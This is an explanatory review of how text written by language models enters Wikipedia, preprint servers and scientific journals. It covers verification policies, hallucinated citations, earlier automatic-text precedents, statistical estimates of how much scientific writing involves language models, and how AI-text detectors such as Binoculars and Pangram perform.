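# AI-generated text in Wikipedia, preprint servers and scientific journals

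## What the shared record is and what counts as contamination

People look up what is already known in Wikipedia, preprint servers and scientific journals. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone may edit. In 2023 it had over 61 million articles in 321 languages, according to *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia. Preprint servers such as arXiv and bioRxiv are public archives for papers that have not yet been through peer review, the checking by other researchers that journals require before publication. Wikipedia and the openly readable scientific literature make up a shared record that others build on, usually without checking it. Search engines take answers from this record, and AI developers train their models on it.

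Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, contributors have added growing amounts of text from language models to the shared record. Some of that text is accurate, but some cites works that do not exist or contains claims that its sources do not support. Critics call the result contamination, but they use the word for at least three different complaints, and one can apply to a text without the others.

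### How a claim gets in

Most changes to Wikipedia appear immediately and are checked afterwards. New articles are a partial exception, since newer editors need approval from experienced ones before they can post them. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to confirm that a claim comes from a reliable published source, and the editor who adds the claim must show that it does. The source must state the information explicitly, not just cover the same general subject. Even an editor who is certain of a fact must wait until a reliable source has published it.

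Anyone who finds that a citation does not support its sentence can add a "failed verification" tag or delete the sentence. But under a footnote to the policy, once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who removes the material must name a specific problem with it. In practice, someone has to get the source and read it, even if it is a printed book or behind a paywall, because editors may not reject a source for being hard to access.

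Wikipedia's "no original research" policy bars claims that no source has made. Editors may not announce discoveries or combine two sourced facts to imply a conclusion that neither source draws. The policy page gives the example of a sentence saying that the United Nations exists to keep the peace and that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Joining the two facts with "but" implies that the organisation has failed, while writing "and only 160 wars" implies that it has done rather well. Language models readily produce connecting phrases of this kind.

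Preprint servers screen submissions lightly. Moderators check that a submission looks like research, belongs in its subject category and contains no obvious plagiarism or danger to public health, but they do not judge whether the results are right. Journal editors reject plainly unsuitable papers and send the rest to a few researchers in the field, who comment on the methods and reasoning and recommend publication, revision or rejection. These reviewers work from the submitted material and rarely rerun an experiment or look up every reference. Wikipedia's editors consider peer-reviewed work usually the most reliable kind of source, so a falsehood that gets past a journal's reviewers looks credible to them.

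None of these people can check everything, so they decide where to look partly by the quality of the prose. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports remarks on this habit from a September 2026 panel by Sage Ross, chief technology officer of a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia. Ross said that editors have traditionally judged a contributor by whether the writing is coherent and shows familiarity with the subject, and that AI "breaks down those signals". Those signals were useful because they were hard to fake. Writing a paragraph in a neutral encyclopedic tone, with apt references, used to require some reading, and people promoting a company or a cause often could not manage the tone. Journal editors could judge a manuscript's author in much the same way from a competent literature review. Judging by prose was always unfair to researchers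 who did sound work but wrote poor English.

### Why a language model produces plausible falsehoods

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

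Here each x is a token and the upright bar means "given". Developers first adjust the model to make this product high for an enormous body of existing text. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. True statements get a high probability when many texts repeat them, which is why models get the capital of France right. The page numbers of an obscure paper from 1997 may appear in three texts or none, but a model citing them still has to produce some digits, and it will probably produce digits in the usual format.

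References are more prone to this than most text because their format is fixed but their details are arbitrary. An invented reference, often called a hallucinated citation, cites an article that doesn't exist. It can look convincing because it combines a surname common in the field, a real journal and a plausible year. A reader can usually expose it in a minute or two by searching a library catalogue.

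Developers then train their models to answer helpfully and to admit ignorance, and many products now search the web before they answer. This makes invented references rarer, but models still produce unsupported citations, in which the cited work exists but does not say what the sentence cites it for. Readers can detect this only by opening the source. Ross told the panel that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that tying a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College and has students write for Wikipedia, told the same panel that every passage a detection program had flagged as AI-generated contained at least one claim that failed verification. This is one teacher's experience with text already under suspicion, but it fits what Ross described.

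### Origin, error and volume

Contamination by origin is the view that machine-written text is a defect in the record even when it is accurate. People who hold it may think that publishing an encyclopedia article or a paper implies that somebody understood it, or they may want a stock of human writing, for instance to train later models on. One objection is that a sentence's origin does not settle whether it is true. Many defenders would grant this but treat origin as a proxy for error, because if machine-written text usually fails when checked, refusing it all takes less work than checking it all. That is reasonable, but it depends on an error rate that changes as models change.

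Contamination by error means false or uncheckable statements that enter the record because nobody verified a model's output. On this account, the person who published the text is at fault, and verification solves the problem.

Contamination by volume happens when so many low-value texts arrive that editors, moderators and readers can no longer sort them. Even if every text is correct, the people who have to look at them run out of time, and good submissions wait longer or get a worse reading.

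Text is machine-written if a language model produced most of its wording and content, and AI-assisted if a person wrote it and a model edited, translated or polished it. The boundary is soft, because a model that turns a person's six bullet points into six paragraphs supplies nearly all the wording and also much of the content, since it has to add claims that the bullet points don't contain. In such cases it helps to ask who supplied the claims and could defend them if a reader asked.

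### Automatic text before language models

Software was generating text for both Wikipedia and the scientific literature long before ChatGPT. In 2005 three MIT students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, released SCIgen, a program that assembles fake computer science papers complete with graphs and citations. On *SCIgen*, the program's web page at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), they wrote that they meant to "maximize amusement, rather than coherence". SCIgen uses a hand-written context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing placeholders with phrases. Those phrases may contain more placeholders, and the program keeps replacing them until only words are left. One rule might turn SENTENCE into "we confirm that THINGS can be made QUALITY", and other rules would replace THINGS and QUALITY with jargon. The students submitted two papers to a conference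 they suspected of low standards. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other without review, as MIT CSAIL recounted in 2015.

Other people then used SCIgen, which was written as a joke, to commit fraud. Publishers withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers in 2014. Cabanac and Labbé (2021) searched for the rest in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*. Their detector found 243 papers from 19 publishers, and they estimated a rate of 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. Publishers had retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still online without a warning, and some were for sale.

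It is hard to see how a competent reviewer could have read any of these papers and passed it. The rate is tiny, but the finding is evidence that peer review was already letting some nonsense through before language models arrived. Cabanac and Labbé found that fraudsters had edited SCIgen's bibliographies to cite real works, which let them manipulate citation counts while the text remained nonsense. Careless use of a language model tends to produce plausible text with fabricated references. After SCIgen but before language models came software that disguises plagiarism by swapping standard scientific terms for synonyms, producing awkward wordings known as tortured phrases. *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, by Cabanac and co-authors, uses those phrases as a clue to fakery and applies the word "contaminating" to bogus papers of every kind.

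Lsjbot is a harder precedent because its output was orderly and sourced. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish physicist, built the program to create Wikipedia articles, mostly on species and places. *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot* (Wilson, 2020) describes the method. Johansson picks a subject area, finds machine-readable databases that cover it and writes template sentences with gaps. The bot fills the gaps from the databases, adds links and categories, and saves the page. In June 2013 the bot took the Swedish edition past a million articles. In *Swedish Wikipedia's millionth article leads to protests*, a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The ed17 and Tony1 (2013) counted about 454,000 bot-made articles out of 1,044,000. Each was about four sentences long and labelled as bot-created.

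Johansson argued that people should not waste their minds on work a machine does equally well, and that a short article may be better than none. Achim Raschka, a prominent editor of the German edition, replied that the millionth article told readers little more than that a species existed and how it was classified. They disagreed about the value and volume of such articles. A commenter on The Signpost's *News and notes* (2013) also complained of errors, saying that the stubs relied on outdated taxonomy, which was spreading to other language editions and to the shared database Wikidata and "polluting" data that people had compiled by hand.

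The same bot went on to fill the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. In 2013 Johansson hoped that the articles would draw readers and that some of them would become editors, though he conceded that this might not happen. By 2020, Wilson reports, Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of that edition's 5,378,570 articles, and none of its ten most active editors was human. One administrator thought that the mass of stubs had put people off creating articles. The edition had almost no editors to begin with, so these figures are not evidence that the bot drove anyone away, but the new editors Johansson hoped for did not come. Cebuano Wikipedia was still second in size to the English edition when Phiddian described it in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (2025). Swedish editors changed their minds about the bot's articles, and their edition has shrunk from a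 peak of about 3.8 million articles in 2016 to about 2.6 million.

Lsjbot could include only what its database contained, so its mistakes followed a pattern, and Johansson could often correct them all with a second run. Mistakes in text from a language model follow no such pattern, so somebody has to find them one at a time, in articles that may not be labeled as AI-generated.

### Five test cases

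Volume is a property of an inflow, so a single text can be tested only for contamination by origin or by error. In the first case, a researcher with weak English does the study, writes the draft and has a model polish the prose. The paper is AI-assisted and does not count as contamination by origin. It is contamination by error only if the polishing altered a claim. The model can change "was associated with" to "led to", for example, and the researcher's weak English makes the change hard to notice. Estimates of how much scientific writing involves a model may well include this paper alongside outright fabrications, so a high figure is not in itself a measure of damage.

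An accurate encyclopedia article written entirely by a model is contamination only by origin. If every sentence matches its source, the article meets the verifiability standard. A critic might answer that nobody knows the article is accurate until someone has checked each citation, which is much of the work of writing it. That is a good reason to require checking, but not to reject the article once it has been checked. English Wikipedia has nonetheless barred such articles since March 2026.

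The verdicts reverse for a human-written paper that contains one invented reference. Under the origin view, the prose is not contamination. If the author took the reference from a chatbot and never looked it up, this is a plain case of contamination by error. If the author made the reference up, or garbled a real one beyond recognition, the reader is just as badly off, but the definition does not apply because no model was involved. Invented references are therefore evidence of unchecked AI output only to the extent that they exceed the number people produced without AI.

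A machine translation that a bilingual editor has checked is AI-assisted text, because the content came from people even though a machine chose nearly every word. A faithful translation of sourced material is not original research under Wikipedia's policy. The editor's check matters because machine translation can get the meaning wrong. Wilson gives the example of "village pump", the name of Wikipedia's discussion forum, which Google Translate could render in Portuguese as "bomb the village". English Wikipedia's translation guide rates an unedited machine translation as worse than no article. Even a careful bilingual check establishes only that the translation matches the original article, not that the original matched its sources.

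A correct proof found by an AI is the hardest case for the origin view. Whether a proof is correct depends only on its steps, which any qualified reader can check and which a program can verify if someone writes them in a formal language. Keeping the proof out of a journal because of its origin would deprive mathematicians of a theorem without preventing any errors. Wikipedia's editors would still have to reject it until a reliable source had published it, as they would a human's proof.

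## How much scientific writing now involves a language model

By the end of 2025, most new biomedical papers contained some text that a language model had written or edited. In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated the share at 89% in December 2025. This is a corpus-level estimate, which means it gives the share of texts in a collection that a model helped write but doesn't identify which ones. It counts any assistance that leaves a trace, from a few polished sentences to a whole paper.

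The evidence that language models are involved in scientific writing is a change in vocabulary. Marker words are ordinary words, such as "delves" or "potential", that became much more frequent in papers after language models spread. People already used these words, so finding one in a paper doesn't prove that a model was involved, but a sudden increase across a million papers is harder to explain any other way.

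### From a word count to a share of papers

Take one marker word, and let q be the fraction of papers in a given month that contain it at least once. Some of those papers had no help from a model, and a fraction p_human of such papers contain the word anyway. A model helped with the rest, which make up a share β of the total, and a fraction p_LLM of them contain the word. So

q = (1 − β) p_human + β p_LLM

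and, solving for the share of assisted papers,

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Researchers can count q directly. For p_human, Holzwarth and colleagues draw a straight line through the word's monthly frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extend it, assuming that human usage would have kept drifting at the same pace. Nobody can observe p_LLM, because few authors say that they used a model. But p_LLM is a fraction and cannot exceed 1, and putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be. That gives a minimum:

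β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, half of all biomedical abstracts in the collection contained the word "these" (q = 0.50), while the old trend predicted a third (p_human = 0.33). The excess of 17 percentage points underestimates β, because many of the assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Dividing by the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word corrects for this and gives 0.17 / 0.67, or about 0.25, so a model helped with at least 25% of abstracts.

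Even the 25% figure assumes that every assisted abstract contains "these", which is plainly false. Counting papers that contain at least one of several marker words addresses this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model helped with half of all papers, and that each marker word appears in 5% of unassisted papers and 20% of assisted ones, independently of the others. One word gives a bound of 8%. With ten words, 40% of unassisted and 89% of assisted papers contain at least one, and the bound rises to 41%. With twenty words it reaches 48%, close to the true 50%.

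Adding marker words stops helping when nearly every human-written paper also contains one, because a small error in p_human then changes the bound a lot. If p_human is 0.99 and q is 0.995, the bound is 50%, but if the true p_human is 0.985, it is 67%. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore ranked 379 marker words by frequency and tried 19 cut-offs, each time including only the words rarer than the cut-off. They discarded the cut-offs that gave unstable answers and kept the highest remaining bound. At the chosen cut-off, almost every paper usually contained one of the words, so replacing p_LLM with 1 made little difference, and they treat the bound as an estimate.

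In simulated collections of 100,000 texts, this procedure came within two percentage points of the true share at every level. The simulation is a good check on the arithmetic but not on the baseline, because the researchers supplied the correct human frequencies. Nobody has those frequencies for real papers written after 2022.

### Biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues analysed 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a US government archive of open-access articles in biomedicine and the life sciences. All the papers had the standard sequence of introduction, methods, results and discussion. For the four sections together, the estimate rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. It was 89% in December 2025.

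A long section gives authors more occasions to use a model, and gives the model more room for its favourite words. To compare sections fairly, the team repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. These are the estimates for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | Signs of assistance anywhere in it | Signs of assistance in a random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
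| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Four sections together | 89% | 40% |

Authors seem to want the most help with arguing and summarising, and the least with listing what they did. Signs of assistance appeared somewhere in 89% of papers, but in only 40% of passages from the body of a paper (bottom row).

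The estimates vary widely by country. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 85% for papers whose first author worked in South Korea, 82% for China and 80% for Taiwan, compared with 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for all others, probably because researchers writing in a second language use models to fix their English.

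The gap in actual use may be smaller than the gap in these numbers. In 2022, before ChatGPT could have mattered, 92% of papers from English-speaking countries already contained at least one word from the set used for this comparison, so that share had little room to rise. The British figure also has a standard error of seven points. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* that native speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd word choices.

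### Astronomy papers and the problem of length

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, analysed the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026. Their estimate uses known cases of assistance, whereas the biomedical study had to use a ceiling instead. They counted how often 38 marker words occur in each paper relative to its length, while Holzwarth and colleagues had checked only whether a word occurs at all.

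A rise in that rate does not by itself show how many papers involved a model. If marker words become twice as common across a field, a model may have helped with every paper and doubled the rate in each, with half of the papers and tripled it, or with a quarter and quintupled it. Estimating the share of papers therefore requires knowing how much a model's help raises the rate in a single paper.

Saad and Ting estimate that 20% of papers were written with help from a language model in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Their statistical model treats papers from before 2020 as unassisted, 392 papers whose authors state that they used a language model as assisted, and all other papers as a mixture of the two kinds. Depending on the quarter, the 392 papers contained marker words for language model use at 2.6 to 6.8 times their pre-2020 rate, but neutral words such as "galaxy"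 and "measured" at only 1.05 to 1.2 times their pre-2020 rate.

The 392 papers are also the weak point, since authors who disclose using a model may write differently from those who don't. Saad and Ting found that if declared papers contain marker words at twice the rate of undeclared assisted ones, the 2025 estimate of 54% rises by 22 points, and if they contain them at half the rate, it falls by 4. An error here is therefore more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high. None of the variants they tried brought it below 36%.

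The same paper contains the most serious objection to the 89% figure. Saad and Ting applied the biomedical team's formula to the full text of their astronomy papers and got 47% for marker words in 2025. They then applied it to ten neutral words, which should have given zero, and got 51%. They attribute this to length, since the median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 to 6,400 words between 2015 and 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

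They ran this test on astronomy papers, so it doesn't show how much length inflated the biomedical estimate. The 255-word passages avoid this problem because they are the same length in every year. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussion sections showed signs of assistance. Because one assisted passage is enough to make a paper assisted, this puts the share of assisted biomedical papers at about two-thirds even without the full-text figure.

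### Why earlier estimates were lower

Until 2026 the published figures were much smaller. Some of the difference is real growth, but much of it comes from method.

Kobak and colleagues had used a simpler version of the marker-word calculation, comparing word frequencies in 14 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. In most years, the words that suddenly became common were nouns tied to a topic, such as "ebola" in 2015, "zika" in 2017 and "coronavirus" in 2020. In the first half of 2024, hundreds of words suddenly became more common at once. Nearly all were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. An outbreak or discovery would not cause this pattern, which is a strong reason to attribute it to language models.

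They estimated the share from the raw gap, q − p_human. Ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave a gap of 11 percentage points, and a separate set of 222 rarer words gave the same. They concluded that models had processed at least 10% of abstracts in 2024, and said that the true share was probably much higher. By the formulas above, the raw gap equals β × (p_LLM − p_human), so it matches the true share only if every assisted abstract contains a marker word and no unassisted one does. In the invented example with ten words, the gap would be 25 points when the true share is 50%. Using the improved formula, the later study estimated the 2024 share at 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers.

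In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) also counted surplus papers, but across all disciplines. The surplus for 2024 was around 730,000 papers, or just over 12% of the world's output. An earlier estimate by the same method was 1.15% to 1.63% for 2023. The frequency of colour words, which Gray used as a control, did not change significantly. The 2024 estimate is also a lower bound, for the same reason.

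The other main approach is a mixture model, which requires samples of a language model's writing. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied one to 1,121,912 papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and the Nature group of journals, dating from January 2020 to September 2024. They took paragraphs from papers older than ChatGPT, had a language model reduce each one to an outline, and had it write the outline out again as a full paragraph. This gave them human and machine versions of the same content. Next they counted how often each word occurs in the sentences of each version. Finally they looked for the mixture of the two that best fits the sentences in new papers:

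D(x) = (1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)

Here x is a sentence, P(x) is its probability in human writing, Q(x) is its probability in model-modified writing, and α is the share of modified sentences. P(x) is the product of p_t for every vocabulary word t that the sentence contains and 1 − p_t for every one it lacks, where p_t is the fraction of human sentences containing t. Q(x) is the same product with fractions taken from the machine versions. The estimate is the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. For example, if the vocabulary is a single word that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 human sentences, 10 of every 10,000 machine sentences and 2 of every 10,000 sentences in new papers, then α is one-ninth, or 11%.

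By September 2024, the estimated share of sentences involving a language model was 22.5% in computer science abstracts on arXiv, 8.9% in abstracts in the Nature journals and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. The biomedical estimate counts papers instead of sentences, so it fully includes a paper in which a language model rewrote one sentence in five, while these estimates count only a fifth of it. The mixture model also misses most light editing. When Liang and colleagues had a language model proofread human-written abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point. They add that their method underestimates high shares, and they had validated it only up to 25%.

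Estimates from mixture models also depend on the machine text used to train them. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that arrived at 35% and 18% because they had used different prompts and models to generate that text. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of arXiv abstracts, likewise found that estimates varied with the choice of words and settings. It also found that the share of text resembling the output of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rose and then fell, as one would expect when authors move to newer models. A mixture model trained on an old chatbot's output will therefore miss more machine text over time.

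### A baseline that nobody can observe

All these methods depend on a baseline, which is how often people would have used the marker words if language models had never appeared. This baseline has not been observable since November 2022, and the estimates are sensitive to it. For the word set used to compare countries, 95% of biomedical papers contained a marker in 2025. The resulting estimate, that 68% of papers involved a language model, implies a baseline of about 84%. If the true baseline were 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%.

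The baseline could have risen because people imitate chatbots. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in unscripted podcasts, where nobody can paste in text. They predicted how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, based on words whose use had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than predicted. They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the participants described new pictures on their own after a three-minute distraction, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

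People do pick up words from chatbots, and this pushes up estimates of assistance. The effect is far too small to matter much for rare words, since "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 abstracts as the old trend predicted. Imitation is harder to rule out for common words. The share of abstracts containing "these" rose by only half, from 33% to 50%, and the words ChatGPT favours most rose by about as much in speech at their peak. But Yakura and colleagues found that the effect in speech was concentrated in those few words and slight across the whole vocabulary, so it would be surprising if people had picked up "these" from a chatbot to the same degree.

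Word counts can understate model use if authors avoid words associated with ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Use of "significant" kept rising. ChatGPT overuses that word too, but few people would find it suspicious. Geng and Trotta infer that authors kept using models but removed the words known as signs of ChatGPT. The timing supports this inference, because the decline began before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May.

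*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, found that 11 of its 17 marker words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and that seven of those 11 had fallen below their pre-ChatGPT levels by 2026. The study instead attributes this decline to newer models using the words less often, because only some of the words declined. But that would also happen if authors avoided only the words they had heard about. Both explanations could be true, since authors may have started the decline and newer models continued it. Yakura and colleagues report that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models had.

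Estimates based on a fixed list of marker words will increasingly run low, because assisted papers now use those words less often. Saad and Ting allow for this by remeasuring the declared papers every quarter. By their estimate, assisted papers contained marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026, while the share of assisted papers kept growing. A ratio of 1.5 is a faint signal, but in tests on artificial data the method still came within about six percentage points of the true share on average, provided that the share was at least 15% and the declared papers were representative.

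They also tried three assumptions about the human baseline after 2020. If it kept rising along its old trend, the 2025 share is 54%. If it stopped rising in 2020, the share is 80%. A baseline that follows the drift of neutral words gives a share in between. The choice of baseline changes the estimate by 26 points, while the statistical error is only 8 points either way, so the difference between 87% in one field and 89% in another is too small to be meaningful. The evidence that assistance had become normal in both fields by early 2026 is much stronger than the evidence for any one percentage.

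### Polishing, drafting and machine-written papers

Surveys give a rough check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten of them. In 2023, between 20% and 27% of respondents said they used a model for tasks such as refining or summarising text. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% said they used one for help with writing.

These numbers are close to the word-based estimates for the same years, but they count people rather than papers. A paper usually has several authors, and it counts as assisted if any of them used a chatbot. If each of five authors had a 30% chance of using one, independently, 83% of papers would be assisted. But someone who has used a model for writing may not have used it on every paper. The surveys therefore make a high figure plausible but don't confirm any particular one.

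Self-reports are more useful for showing what researchers do with the models. Of 5,229 researchers who answered a survey in spring 2024, 28% had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Nearly all the astronomers who declared their use said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. However, people may be more willing to admit to editing than to drafting, and only 0.81% of astronomy papers in 2025 declared any use, about one for every 66 that showed signs of assistance.

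Detectors, programs that score how likely it is that a model wrote a given text, give much lower figures. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 7,251 articles in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. The detector flagged no articles from January 2022 and 11.3% of those from March 2025. The threshold for flagging was more than 10% model-generated text, so the detector could easily miss a paper with a few polished paragraphs. It flagged only six of the 15 articles that disclosed help from a model.

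Richard She's *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026) used a different detector on 13 well-known biomedical journals. It flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of papers from 2025, but only six papers out of 5,077 appeared to be entirely machine-written. The detector had flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, so false alarms are unlikely to account for much of the 12.4%. It is less clear how much AI-generated text the detector misses, because the test for this used sections that a model had completely rewritten, not ones it had tidied up.

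The word-based estimate for biomedical papers in the same year, 2025, was 77%. The two estimates cover different journals, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the detector flags passages composed by a model, while the word counts also pick up human-written text that a model has polished. If so, machine-written papers were still rare in these journals that year, though AI assistance was the norm.

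None of these figures is an error rate. Someone has to look up authors' references to find out how often they publish a model's output without checking it.

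## Telling whether a single text was machine-written

Editors can use detectors to judge whether a model wrote a particular new article, which corpus-level estimates cannot show. A detector scores the text and flags it if the score falls on the machine-written side of a threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

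### Measuring predictability

Language models favour likely words, so their output tends to be unsurprising to other language models. People make odder choices. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity, whose logarithm is an average over the L tokens of a text s:

log PPL(s) = −(1/L) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)]

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the negative of the sum in brackets, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

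Perplexity alone makes a poor detector, because an odd request produces odd text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a passage that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Those two words rarely meet, and the passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second quantity, cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another, closely related model at each point in the text:

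B(s) = log PPL(s) / log X-PPL(s)

When the next word is hard for anyone to guess, both quantities rise and the ratio stays about the same. Human text scores around 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73.

Binoculars needs no samples of machine writing, so it can detect text from models that its developers never tested. It caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news stories, fiction and student essays while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. But its score only measures how easily a model could have produced a text. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because models have largely memorised it. Most models have also trained on Wikipedia, so old human-written articles could be at some risk of being wrongly flagged too.

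### Learning from examples

Pangram's commercial detector is a trained classifier. To build the training set, the company took human-written texts, had three commercial language models edit them using 303 prompts, and generated a fully machine-written counterpart of each. Since the company had the originals, it could label every edited text with the amount of editing.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how Pangram splits a long text into segments, scores each one and combines the results. In the version documented in the company's own model card, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the final score runs from 0 to 1. Up to 0.25 counts as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher as AI. A score of 0.6 therefore indicates moderate AI assistance, not a 60% chance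 that a model wrote the text.

GPTZero, another commercial detector, gives three probabilities: that a model wrote the whole text, that a person did, and that the text is a mix of the two. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff note in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) that outsiders can learn little about how it works. It seems to draw on both approaches, since its makers have tuned it on ChatGPT's output and it also uses perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text.

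### Thresholds and base rates

To set a threshold, developers run the detector on texts they know people wrote, usually from before November 2022, and choose a score that only a small share of them cross. That share is the false positive rate. With a stricter threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more machine-written ones.

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of flags are right. Suppose that editors run a detector on 1,000 new articles, and that it catches 80% of machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The result depends heavily on how many of the articles are machine-written to begin with:

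| | If 5% are machine-written | If 0.5% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles | 50 | 5 |
| Correct flags (80%) | 40 | 4 |
| Human-written articles | 950 | 995 |
| Wrong flags (1%) | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 29% |

If π is the share of texts that are machine-written, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f). When machine text is rare, f matters far more than s. With a false positive rate of 0.02% instead of 1%, 95% of flags would be correct even in the right-hand column. Editors can also raise π by running the detector only on articles that already look suspicious. If half of those are machine-written, 99% of flags are correct even with the original false positive rate of 1%.

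### What independent tests of Pangram have found

Pangram's makers claim false positive rates far below 1%. For version 3.3, Masrour and colleagues report false positive rates of 0.02% on academic writing in English and 0.01% on biomedical papers. They also report that the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 machine-written academic texts when rounded to two decimal places. For Pangram 4, released later in 2026, the company claims that the detector raises one false alarm per 24,000 documents and catches 99.66% of machine-written text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026).

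Researchers outside Pangram have tested several versions of its detector. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), Jabarian and Imas compared leading detectors in 2025 and found that only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a small check on human texts from a public benchmark and plain output from recent models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector on passages by 99 well-known authors and on machine-written passages that either answered a simple prompt or imitated one of those authors.

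Two other tests used scientific abstracts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions reduce old abstracts to key points and expand those points into abstracts again. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports a test on 100 arXiv abstracts from 2010 and machine-written counterparts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers web pages from a control period and a multilingual benchmark.

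| Test | Pangram version | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | not stated | 0 of 200 | none |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0% with simple prompts, 10% with imitation |
| *Hitting a Moving Target* | 3.2 | 0 of 100 | 66% for GPT-5.4 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts |

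The test results are consistent with the company's claims about false positives. One in 5,000 equals the 0.02% it gives for academic writing, and two in 20,100 is compatible with one in 24,000. However, Pangram missed more machine-written texts in these tests than the company's claims would suggest. It most often missed abstracts from Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta, labelling four in five of them fully human. Part of the reason may be that a model working from a real abstract's key points stays close to the original.

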